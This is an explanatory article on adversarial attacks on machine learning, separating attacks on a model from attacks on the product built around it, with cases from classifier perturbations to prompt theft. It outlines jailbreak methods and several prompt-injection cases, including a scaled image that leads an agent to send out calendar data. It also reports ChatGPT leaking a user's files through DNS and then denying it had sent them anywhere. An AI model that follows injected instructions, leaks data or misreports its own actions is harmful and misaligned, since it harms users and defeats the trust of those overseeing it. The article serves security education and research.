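# What counts as an adversarial attack on a machine learning model: the model itself and the product built around it

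## What a model is, what a product adds, and what an attack is

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model, or a system that contains it, do something its owner does not want. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such models recognise road signs, sort email and answer customers' questions. People use the term "adversarial attack" for quite different events. For example, a researcher might slightly alter a picture of a stop sign so that a classifier labels it a speed limit sign. A user might coax a chatbot into giving instructions it normally refuses to give. Someone else might copy the chatbot's hidden instructions, or guess an administrator's password and rewrite them. Retraining the model might help with the altered stop sign, but it would not prevent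 someone from guessing the password. Classifying these events therefore starts with distinguishing the model from the product a company builds around it.

### The model as a function

A model consists of its parameters θ, which are numbers (often billions of them) set by training, and the function f_θ that they determine. Given an input x, the function returns an output y = f_θ(x). For an image classifier, x is a grid of pixel values and y is a list of scores, one per class. For a language model, x is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words in numerical form), and y is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next token. To produce a sentence, software outside the function uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and calls the function again.

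Using the model does not change θ. A chatbot that seems to remember last week's conversation does so because other software saved the text and put it back into x. x is also the function's only input, so anything a company wants a language model to take into account, such as a company rule or today's stock levels, has to be included in it.

### A shop's chat assistant, one layer at a time

Suppose a shop that sells garden tools online wants an assistant on its website. It rents a language model from a provider instead of training one. The shop's server sends text to the provider's server and gets text back, and the shop pays by the token.

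When a customer types a question about a spade, the shop's server first cleans up the text, for example by cutting it if it is too long and removing invisible characters. A tokeniser on the provider's side then turns the text into token numbers. The tokeniser is on the border between model and product, because it is separate software but the model's parameters work properly only with the tokeniser that the provider used in training. It can also matter to an attacker, because two strings that look identical on a screen can become different token sequences.

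The shop places a system prompt before the customer's words, instructing the assistant to discuss only gardening and orders, to promise no refund after thirty days, and to keep quiet about a sale that starts on 1 March. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that such instructions typically come before other input and may carry more trust. The model f_θ receives the shop's rules and the customer's question as one sequence, with no separate channel for the more trusted text, and if it gives the rules priority, it does so because of its training.

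Sampling settings govern how the software picks each token. The software usually turns the model's raw scores z into probabilities by p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is the temperature, which the shop sets. Suppose that for some forbidden request the score of "Sorry" is one point above that of "Sure", and every other token has a negligible probability. The reply then opens with "Sorry" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. If a customer asks ten times in fresh conversations, the probability of getting at least one "Sure" is about 96% at T = 1 and 72% at T = 0.5, even though the model's parameters are the same.

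Filters check the customer's message on the way in and the reply on the way out, and block or replace what they catch. They are safeguards, here meaning components outside the model, although a filter is often a small model itself.

Retrieval fetches documents relevant to the question (the catalogue, the returns policy, other customers' reviews) and pastes passages from them into x. Tools let the model's output trigger actions outside the chat window. The model still produces only text, but when it writes a request in an agreed format, code on the shop's server determines whether to carry it out, for example by looking up an order or paying a refund.

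The provider's programming interface accepts requests from anyone who holds a valid key, and the shop's server holds one. Customers log in to accounts so that the assistant can find their orders, and a rate limit stops any one account from sending more than, say, thirty messages an hour. This limits how often a customer, such as the one who asks ten times, can repeat a request.

The configuration is everything the operator can change without retraining the model, including the prompt, the temperature, the shop's own filters and the list of tools. Different parties control different parts of the product, and outsiders can access some of those parts by design.

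| Part | Who sets it | What an outsider can put into it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Provider, by training | Nothing through the chat |
| Tokeniser and preprocessing | Provider and shop respectively | Any text |
| System prompt | Shop | Nothing, while the shop's logins hold |
| Sampling settings | Shop, within the provider's limits | Nothing |
| Filters | Provider and shop, each its own | Text to judge |
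| Retrieval | Shop | Reviews |
| Tools | Shop | Requests, by way of the model's output |
| Programming interface | Provider | Nothing without a key |
| Accounts and rate limits | Shop for customers, provider for the shop | New accounts |

Two products can share a model and differ by only one layer around it. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 is for general use and Mythos 5 is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5's safeguards pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, attributes the difference to safety classifiers that can decline requests and that Mythos 5 lacks.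 In Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*, a spokesperson said the difference is "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow".

Anthropic also told Semafor that hackers had tried to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and that none had succeeded. This claim is about the product and is not evidence that the model's parameters alone would resist an attack. The spokesperson said that without its safeguards, the model would be exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

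The layers also affect ordinary performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again share their parameters, but that Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, because its cyber safeguards interfere with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. paddo also reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. If so, someone who thinks they have broken Fable 5.1 may have broken the fallback model instead.

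### Policy, vulnerability and attack

Security engineers had a vocabulary for this long before chatbots. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), also known as RFC 4949, ties most of it to the security policy, the rules for how a system protects its sensitive and critical resources. An asset is a resource that the policy requires the system to protect, or that the system needs for its mission. The shop's assets include customers' addresses, the date of the sale and the money that the refund tool can pay out. The provider also has assets in the product, most importantly the model's parameters.

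A vulnerability is a flaw or weakness that someone could use to violate the policy. Shirey distinguishes flaws of design, of implementation, and of operation and management. A refund tool that pays whatever the model requests without checking the order record has a design flaw. A filter that misses banned words in capital letters has an implementation flaw, and an employee who pastes the shop's key into public code creates an operational flaw. Weaknesses in the model's parameters fit this scheme badly because they come from training, and nobody designed or coded them. An exploit is one way of using a vulnerability. A sob story about a broken rake may get an undeserved refund, and so may a forged receipt. If the shop blocks only the rake story, the vulnerability remains, and the forged receipt may still work.

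The usual security goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when one customer reads another's address. Integrity fails when someone corrupts the shop's data or makes the assistant work against its purpose, for instance by getting it to refund a return that never happened. Availability fails when authorised users cannot use the service when they need it, perhaps because someone has used up the month's budget with messages that produce very long replies. Vassilev and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers tend to say "privacy" where security engineers say "confidentiality", and use it for secrets about the model as well as for personal data. For generative systems they add misuse, in which a user gets round the owner's restrictions, such as those meant to prevent harm to others. A customer who gets a recipe for poison from the garden assistant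 has arguably damaged its integrity, but the likely victim is someone with no connection to the shop.

Shirey defines an attack as an intentional act by which someone tries to get past a system's security services and violate its policy. A typing error that makes the assistant quote the wrong price is therefore a failure rather than an attack, though typing the same string on purpose would be an attack. The definition also covers attempts that fail. The *attack* entry in NIST's online glossary lists four alternative definitions, which disagree on this point. Two refer to attempts, while another requires "the realization of some specific threat" to confidentiality, integrity, accountability or availability. Anyone who reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a stated goal, has to count failed attempts as attacks, because under the stricter definition the rate would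 always be 100%.

An attacker also doesn't have to break in. Shirey's "inside attack" comes from someone who has authorised access but uses it in a way that the party granting it did not approve. A logged-in customer with a forged receipt fits this definition rather well.

Under this definition, an attack must violate a policy, and a set of parameters has no policy until someone states what it should do. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a language model, runs it at home and gets it to write an insult. The model produced a probable continuation of its input, as it always does, and no rule forbade the insult, so this was not an attack. If the same model runs behind the shop's website, with a rule that the assistant must be polite, a customer who deliberately provokes the same insult has violated that policy.

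The correct output of an image classifier also depends on what people intend, even though a stop sign is a stop sign under any policy. f_θ returns only scores. People decided that a particular score stands for "stop" and should be highest for pictures of stop signs, and they recorded that decision when they labelled the training data. Vassilev and colleagues also rely on people's intentions when they define an integrity violation as an attacker forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives", since someone must have intended those objectives.

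A developer can set a policy and train the model to follow it, for example by refusing questions about explosives. The trained refusal is a security mechanism stored in the model's parameters. It enforces the developer's policy, which may differ from that of the company renting the model. A pupil who gets the garden shop's assistant to write a school essay breaks the shop's rules and costs it money, but the provider may not object, since it sells text by the token.

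Nearly the same procedure can have two different names, depending on whether it is authorised. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers. In one form of model extraction, an outsider does much the same to copy a model without permission. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, say the fundamental difference is one of intent and legitimacy. They add that many providers explicitly prohibit distillation in their terms of service, which are a written policy.

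### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence, for anything from a piece of data to a whole environment. For the shop, one threat model might describe a customer who wants an undeserved refund, has one account and knows nothing about the system prompt. Another might describe a rival who wants the date of the sale and can open a hundred accounts.

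People most often describe an attacker as white-box if they can see the model's parameters and black-box if they can't. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker who knows the whole machine learning system, including its training data, and use "gray-box" for one who knows some of it, perhaps the architecture but not the parameters. They acknowledge that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case.

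These labels were easier to apply when the target was a lone classifier. The shop's customer has black-box access to the product but less than that to the model, because the shop puts its own text around every message and filters the reply. The shop has black-box access to the model and complete knowledge of its own configuration. If the provider also publishes the parameters for download, the customer gains white-box access to the model but still doesn't know the system prompt. It is therefore incomplete to say that an attacker had black-box access without specifying what they had access to.

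### The narrow and the broad use of "adversarial attack"

In the narrow sense, an adversarial attack is an input that someone has built to make a model err. Vassilev and colleagues' glossary defines an "adversarial example" as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Stricter definitions also limit how far the modified sample may differ from the original. The attacker targets the model f_θ through its input x and succeeds if the output y is wrong. The narrow sense leaves out the shop's keys, accounts and refund tool.

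In the broad use of the term, an adversarial attack is any hostile act against a system that contains a model. Kiribuchi and colleagues come close to this use, defining an AI system as an information system with AI models among its components and describing eleven types of adversarial attack on such systems. These include crafted inputs, Rowhammer (a technique that induces errors in a computer's memory chips), and code injection, in which someone distributes a model with malicious code inside. The infected file can compromise the machine that loads it even if the model's parameters are flawless. But they assume ordinary defences against intruders, and they leave out a break-in that ends in the theft of a model unless the intruder interferes with processes specific to AI.

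The field that Vassilev and colleagues call adversarial machine learning lies between the two. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems, including tampering with training data. Attacks on the hosting platform belong to traditional cybersecurity. Attacks that AI agents carry out on other systems are separate from all of these because the model is not the target.

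Suppose a customer of the shop finds a string of odd characters that makes the assistant describe a hedge trimmer as safe for toddlers. This is an adversarial attack under all of these definitions. Suppose instead that a rival guesses the password to the shop's dashboard and edits the system prompt so that the assistant makes the same claim. Only the broadest definition counts this as an adversarial attack, because the model followed its instructions correctly.

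## Adversarial examples and jailbreaks: attacks on the model itself

The narrow sense of "adversarial attack" can be defined formally for classifiers. Let c(x) be the correct label of an input x, and let f_θ(x) be the class with the highest score. Let A(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker may turn x into, such as all pictures in which no pixel differs from its value in x by more than a small amount ε. An adversarial example is an input x′ in A(x) for which f_θ(x′) ≠ c(x′).

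Researchers usually keep A(x) small. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes a sample "modified very slightly" to cause a misclassification. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a real example with a small, well-crafted change.

### Ten thousand small changes

A model that only adds up weighted features can show how a tiny change flips a label. Suppose the features are the 10,000 pixels of a grey picture, each with a brightness between 0 and 1 and a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "speed limit sign". One picture scores 0.6. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score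 by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4. The label flips to "speed limit sign", although each pixel's brightness has changed by less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

If the changes were the same size but a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down, most of them would cancel out and the score would typically move by only about 0.01. The number of pixels also matters, because in a picture of 100 pixels even the attacker's chosen changes would move the score by only 0.01.

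In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy give the general rule that the score shifts by ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change to any one feature, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of features. The shift grows with n even though no feature changes by more than ε. They tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits whose pixels they had changed by 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

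In a neural network the weights do not act on the pixels directly, so the attacker computes a gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the direction of such an attack than in a random direction, which counts against this explanation. The arithmetic above is still correct for linear models, but researchers disagree about why deep networks have the same weakness. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) summarises several rival explanations. According to one, networks learn patterns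 that do predict the label in the training data but that people don't use, so the errors are errors only by a human standard.

### Two experiments from 2013

Spammers were disguising words to get past filters years before researchers altered a picture of a panda to fool an image classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, treated such evasion as an optimisation problem and tested it on PDF files carrying malicious code. Their classifiers judged a file by how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in it. Because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one tends to corrupt the file, they allowed their simulated attacker only to raise the counts.

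Biggio and colleagues set the classifiers to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. A linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features as in the example above, missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. An attacker who couldn't see the trained classifier, but who used its answers on 100 files to train a substitute, did only slightly worse. Neural networks were much harder to evade with the basic attack, because their scores were often so flat that the gradient gave no direction to follow. They became easier to evade when the attack also made the malicious files' keyword counts more like those of harmless files.

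Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" for images altered to make a network misclassify them. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The networks withstood random noise better, still classifying about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when the noise made them hard for people to read.

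The two teams limited the attacker's changes for different reasons. In the PDF experiment, the attacker still needed the file to deliver its malicious code. Szegedy and colleagues wanted changes so small that a person would see the same object.

### What counts as correct

The formula at the start of this section contains a reference for what is correct (c), a limit on the change (A) and a target (f_θ). The usual definition also includes the attacker's intention, which appears only in the text around the formula. Any of these four conditions can fail while the others hold.

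Papers differ on which reference to use in the formula. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions in the literature. These compare the model's output on the altered input with its output on the original, with the correct label of the original, or with the correct label of the altered input. The table applies each definition to a handwritten 3.

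| Case | Differs from the old output | Differs from the old correct label | Differs from the new correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model said 3. After a tiny change people still see a 3, but the model says 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model said 3. The attacker redraws the digit until people see an 8, and the model says 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model said 3. The attacker redraws the digit until people see an 8, but the model still says 3 | No | No | Yes |
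| Model said 8 from the start. After a tiny change people still see a 3, and the model still says 8 | No | Yes | Yes |

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the comparison with the new correct label because only it guarantees an actual mistake. In the second row the model is right, so it would be odd to call the attack successful. The definitions agree if the model was right about the original and the change is too small to alter the correct label, and researchers often assume both. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives the practical reason for using a different comparison, which is that nobody has labelled the altered inputs, so the comparison with the new label is usually impossible to measure.

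Some inputs have no agreed label. The organisers of a contest described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) excluded such pictures by asking several people whether each one showed a bird, a bicycle or something ambiguous, and keeping only those that everyone agreed were obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle. People's judgements are also not perfectly stable. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues found that images which fooled many vision models also swayed people who had little time to look. If people are unsure whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, a model that changes its answer between the two is unstable, but nobody can say it has made a mistake.

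### Errors that nobody planned

Models also fail on inputs that nobody has tampered with. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) presents unmodified photographs that reliably fool many classifiers. The photographs are "natural" in the sense that nobody altered them, but people did select them for this effect. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how the curators of the main set of 7,500 images ran a standard network on photographs that users had uploaded, and threw out those that it labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence.

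Whether these are adversarial examples depends on how much intention matters. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), whose first author was Ian Goodfellow, defines them as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt this definition and say the important thing is that an adversary supplied the input, not that the input is special in some way. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* argues instead that a proper definition should not depend on what anyone intended, and treats misclassification as a necessary condition.

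Studies of f_θ can ignore intention, because the function returns the same scores whoever supplies the picture. But deciding whether someone attacked a system requires considering intention, since Shirey defines an attack as an intentional act. If a tourist uploads a photograph that happens to fool a content filter, the filter has made an ordinary error. Someone who collects such photographs and uploads them to get past the filter is attacking the system, even though the photographs are unaltered.

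Gilmer and colleagues call the simplest version of this the test set attack, in which the adversary submits ordinary inputs and hopes the model gets one wrong. They found people doing something close to it for fun with "Not Hotdog", a phone app for checking whether a picture contains a hot dog. Users with no apparent expertise in machine learning fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

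Under some conditions, a classifier's ordinary errors also guarantee that attackers can cause more errors by altering inputs. Diochnos and colleagues proved this for inputs that are random strings of bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of 10,000-bit strings, an attacker can turn about half of all strings into ones it gets wrong by flipping roughly 117 bits, and 99% of them by flipping roughly 234. Diochnos and colleagues warn that their proof does not cover realistic data such as images.

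### How large a change

OpenAI's definition puts no limit on the size of the change, but most research on defences does. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether real attackers face such a limit. They sorted attackers by what each was free to submit and looked for a plausible example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None that they found compelling |
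| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to escape a copyright detector |
| Anything that would not look suspicious to a person | A disguised face that has to get past a camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Anything at all | A fake face held up to a stolen phone |

More than fifty papers on defences had nevertheless assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Many cited the stop sign as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker can make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A subtle change might be harder to notice and so last longer, but the attacker has no reason to give up if it fails.

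The usual measures of how much an image has changed also match human perception poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most pictures these measures count it as a large change because nearly every pixel takes a new value. Gilmer and colleagues showed this mismatch by testing the best available defence for handwritten digits, which its designers had built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered only the background, by as much as they liked, and the model failed on every image even though the digits were still easy to read.

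Researchers limit the size of the change because a small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so they can test millions of altered pictures without asking anyone what they show. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant small changes as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems, but so far they had not. The limit is therefore part of a testing method, and an attack can be defined without it. Biggio and colleagues could allow large additions because adding keywords leaves the malicious code in place, so the file stays malicious however many are added. The bird-or-bicycle contest also had no limit and instead relied on people to agree about each picture.

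### Which model

An adversarial example is built to fool a particular model. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool each of six small models, then tested them on the other five. Depending on the pair of models, between 2% and 87% of the digits fooled a model they were not built for. It therefore makes little sense to call a picture adversarial without naming the model. An attacker who cannot see the target model can still build examples against a substitute and hope that they also fool the target.

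A model can also stay just as vulnerable while the product around it becomes harder to attack. OpenAI's article describes a classifier that reports only its most likely class, without the probabilities. Small changes to the picture then usually don't change the answer, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the model still misclassifies every picture it misclassified before, and an attacker can find such pictures by training a substitute model. In the terms of the previous section, the operator has changed the configuration but not f_θ.

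Knocking over the stop sign fails this condition in a different way. The attack may make the car drive through the junction, but if the camera's picture shows no sign, the model is correct not to report one.

The target of an adversarial attack doesn't have to be learned from data. Gilmer and colleagues point out that crafted inputs can also fool a hand-written classification rule or a human inspector, and that camouflage did so long before computers. They single out learned models on practical grounds, because people use these models in important applications and their failures can be hard to predict from ordinary testing.

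### From "correct" to "within policy"

A language model asked to write a slogan for a spade has no single correct output, since thousands of slogans would do. But its developer can set a policy on which replies the model should not give. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse or that an operator instructed it to refuse. The user is looking for an input x that leads to a reply outside P, the set of replies that the policy permits. Because of sampling, the same x may lead to a refusal on one try and a forbidden reply on the next.

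The size limit disappears in this setting. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (LLMs are large language models). Researchers needed the limit for image classifiers because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog does not fool the classifier; the altered picture must still show a cat. A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, because instructions for a bomb are unwelcome whatever the user typed to get them. Users have succeeded with role play, very long prompts and strings of gibberish. Rando and colleagues add that someone who can download the parameters can retrain them until the model stops refusing. This gets the attacker the forbidden text, whereas retraining an image classifier to fail would only ruin the attacker's own copy. Strictly speaking, the attacker has replaced f_θ with another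 function instead of finding an input on which f_θ fails.

Some researchers think this makes jailbreaks the easier problem, because a model only has to avoid certain replies altogether, whereas a classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. The problem is also harder because few replies are forbidden in every context. Even one company's policy can depend on who is asking, as with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

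The deeper problem is how to define P. Developers want to rule out "harmful" replies, but as Rando and colleagues point out, "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the reply for set phrases. Later ones mostly ask another language model to judge it, but the judge needs a definition of harm too. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it's harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. And a defence whose output filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while failing wherever the judge fails.

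A customer might ask the garden shop's assistant how to turn weedkiller into a poison for a neighbour's dog, and the assistant might reply "Sure" and describe a procedure that would not work. An automated check that looks for refusal phrases would count this as a successful jailbreak. A chemist might say that the customer got nothing useful, while the provider's policy team might object to the willing tone whether or not the procedure works. No ground-truth label exists to settle the disagreement. Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge also struggle with such judgements, for example whether a bomb design would work. It is also unclear which inputs should count as jailbreaks, since a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence has found no meaningful weakness.

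Rando and colleagues conclude that research on attacking and defending language models may go another decade without meaningful progress, and they recommend narrower, formally defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding. This recommendation is in tension with an earlier complaint by Gilmer and colleagues that the best-defined problem in the field had little to do with real attackers. For example, a jailbreak contest that let users add only ten words to a fixed request would be easy to score, but real users would not face that limit. Rando and colleagues raise this objection themselves, as the view that the field has moved on from toy problems to real security. They accept that showing a real danger can be valuable even when nobody can define the harm precisely, and ask researchers to say whether they aim to show such a danger or to advance scientific understanding.

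A jailbreak can have a clear ground truth when the rule it breaks is narrow enough. Anyone can check whether the assistant revealed that the sale starts on 1 March, or promised a refund on a spade bought forty days ago. But the model's provider never trained the shop's most checkable rules into the model.

### A rule that stands only in the system prompt

Suppose a customer tells the assistant a sad story and it promises a refund that breaks the shop's thirty-day rule. That rule is in the system prompt, not in the model's parameters. At a shop that accepts returns for sixty days, the same model could have made the same promise properly. So it may seem that the customer attacked the shop's product and that nothing was wrong with the model.

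That conclusion confuses the reference with the target. The shop's policy determines which reply is correct, but f_θ produced the reply. The system prompt is also part of x, so the model would have received a different x at the other shop, and different inputs can have different correct outputs. Here x contained a clear rule followed by a story, and the provider had trained the model to give the operator's rules priority over the customer's wishes. The customer's words made the model fail at this, while the shop's accounts, server and prompt all worked as intended. This meets the conditions for an attack on the model, even though the rule belongs to the product.

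The answer changes if the provider never trained the model to give a system prompt priority. A generous reply that continues the story is then ordinary behaviour, and the weakness is the shop's decision to rely on the model to enforce a refund policy. The answer also changes if the shop forgot to write the rule down, because the model then broke no rule. A vague rule makes the answer unclear. An instruction to "discuss only gardening" does not settle whether the assistant may give a recipe for nettle soup, so a reply containing one is like a picture that is neither clearly a bird nor clearly a bicycle.

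Even after the model promises a refund, the customer gets the money only if the refund tool also fails to check the order record. The story might also have reached the model without the customer typing it, for example in a product review that the retrieval system pasted into x. That would make it a prompt injection, which depends on how the product handles text from outsiders.

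## Attacks on the product around the model

A user who tells a model a sad story and gets it to promise an undeserved refund exploits only a weakness in the model. Other attacks need a flaw outside the model's parameters, for example in a server, a network setting or the code that prepares the input. In some of these attacks, the model does nothing unusual. Prompt injection, however, depends so heavily on the model's behaviour that security researchers disagree about whether the flaw is in the product at all.

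### Stolen prompts

From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, with web links and passwords in them as bait. Each link or password appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt (Network Security Magazine, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*). Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the experiment exposed three breaches at AI providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored settings that prohibited keeping data.

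Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes the worst case, in which thieves took a couple of hundred keys to accounts at Amazon's cloud service, tried some of them within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The keys were bait, but the provider was processing real customers' prompts alongside them, and the thieves almost certainly copied those too. Three breached providers is a minimum, because this kind of experiment can't detect a thief who copies a prompt but never uses the secret in it. A stolen key alone also doesn't show whether the thief broke in from outside or worked for the provider.

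The theft did not depend on the models making a mistake, and it would have worked just as well on a model that refused every request. If the garden shop had rented its model from one of these providers, the thieves could have read its customers' addresses and the date of its sale. They would also have had its hidden system prompt without asking the model for it.

Some of what Dragos found may not count as an attack. Several resellers on a marketplace for AI services could read and keep customers' prompts using standard logging, without exploiting any vulnerability. Shirey's definition of an inside attack covers using authorised access in an unapproved way, so whether this was an attack depends on what the resellers had agreed to. Some prompts sent to US-based providers also reached Chinese AI organisations, and one planted link turned up in a company's internal chat in China. According to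 Cybernews, Moore concluded that a privacy flag binds only the first recipient of a prompt.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting providers, dropped three of them after the findings. According to Network Security Magazine, OpenRouter said the breach did not involve its own systems. It also withdrew 125 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a model) from its list of those that keep no data, some as a precaution. A shop that rents a model through such a service depends on the security of companies it may never have heard of.

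### A hidden way out of ChatGPT

In the next case, the model sent the data out, but the flaw was in the network around it. ChatGPT can run code in a container, a closed-off environment on OpenAI's servers, for instance to draw a chart from an uploaded spreadsheet. OpenAI restricts direct connections from the container to the internet. According to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), one path remained open, and a single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT leak a user's messages and uploaded files through it.

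The path was the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses. A computer that cannot connect to a website may still be able to look up its address, and that request travels to a server run by whoever owns the name. If an attacker owns the name and the request contains private data, the attacker receives the data.

Check Point's researchers tried this with a PDF of laboratory results that included a patient's name. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* reports that the researchers' server received sensitive data from the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the information to a third party, it said it had not.

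In this attack, the victim enters the malicious prompt. An attacker might publish it in a list of productivity prompts and wait for people to paste it into their own conversations. The model then receives it as part of the user's message, so its source doesn't mark it as untrusted. Check Point's researchers also describe using a customised version of ChatGPT that already contains the malicious instructions.

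A model that recognised and refused such prompts would have made the theft harder, but Check Point's researchers found that the same channel could also give an attacker a remote shell. With a shell, the attacker can run commands in the container without going through the model. OpenAI deployed a fix on 20 February 2026. The company told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026). It is not known whether anyone used the channel before the fix.

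### A picture that appears only after resizing

Many image models accept only pictures of a certain size, so the product shrinks larger uploads. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels and the model takes 500 by 500. The simplest way to shrink it is to keep one pixel from every 8 by 8 block. An attacker who knows which pixel is kept in each block can replace those 250,000 pixels with a second picture and leave the other 15,750,000 unchanged. A person who opens the upload sees the original photograph, perhaps with faint specks, but the model receives only the second picture.

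If s is the scaling step, the product computes f_θ(s(x)), and the attacker has chosen x so that s(x) shows something different from x. Suppose x looks like a turtle and s(x) is a clear picture of a rifle. A model that answers "rifle" has labelled its input correctly, even though the product has mislabelled the upload. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about θ, and the same file works against any model that receives its images from the same scaling step.

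Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, studied the scaling functions in software libraries that many machine learning systems use. They traced the weakness to methods that let only a few of the original pixels influence the result. Methods that use every pixel resist the attack. If the software averages each block of 64 pixels, turning one of them from white to black darkens the average by 1/64, or less than 2%. To produce a black pixel, the attacker has to blacken the whole block, which people would see. The defence changes a line of code in the preprocessing and leaves the model as it is.

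The security company Trail of Bits used the same trick against several of Google's AI products in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). The scaled picture contained written instructions, which the model followed. In one demonstration, a command-line tool set to act without asking the user sent data from the user's calendar to an outside address. The scaling step hid the text from the user, but the attack also depended on the model following instructions in a picture and on the tool's settings letting it act on them. Trail of Bits advised developers to show users the picture exactly as the model receives it and to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions.

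### An override beside the model

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a model to score files as harmless or malicious. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reported finding a second component that could overrule the main model's verdict. It appeared to be meant to prevent false alarms about certain legitimate programs, including a popular video game. The researchers copied strings of text from the game's program file and added them to the end of malicious files. The altered files still ran, but the product now judged most of them harmless. Skylight said this worked for all ten of the most common malicious programs of the time and for nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

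The method resembles the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues. They used a classifier's gradient to find what to add, while Skylight's researchers read logs and reverse-engineered the software until they understood the exception.

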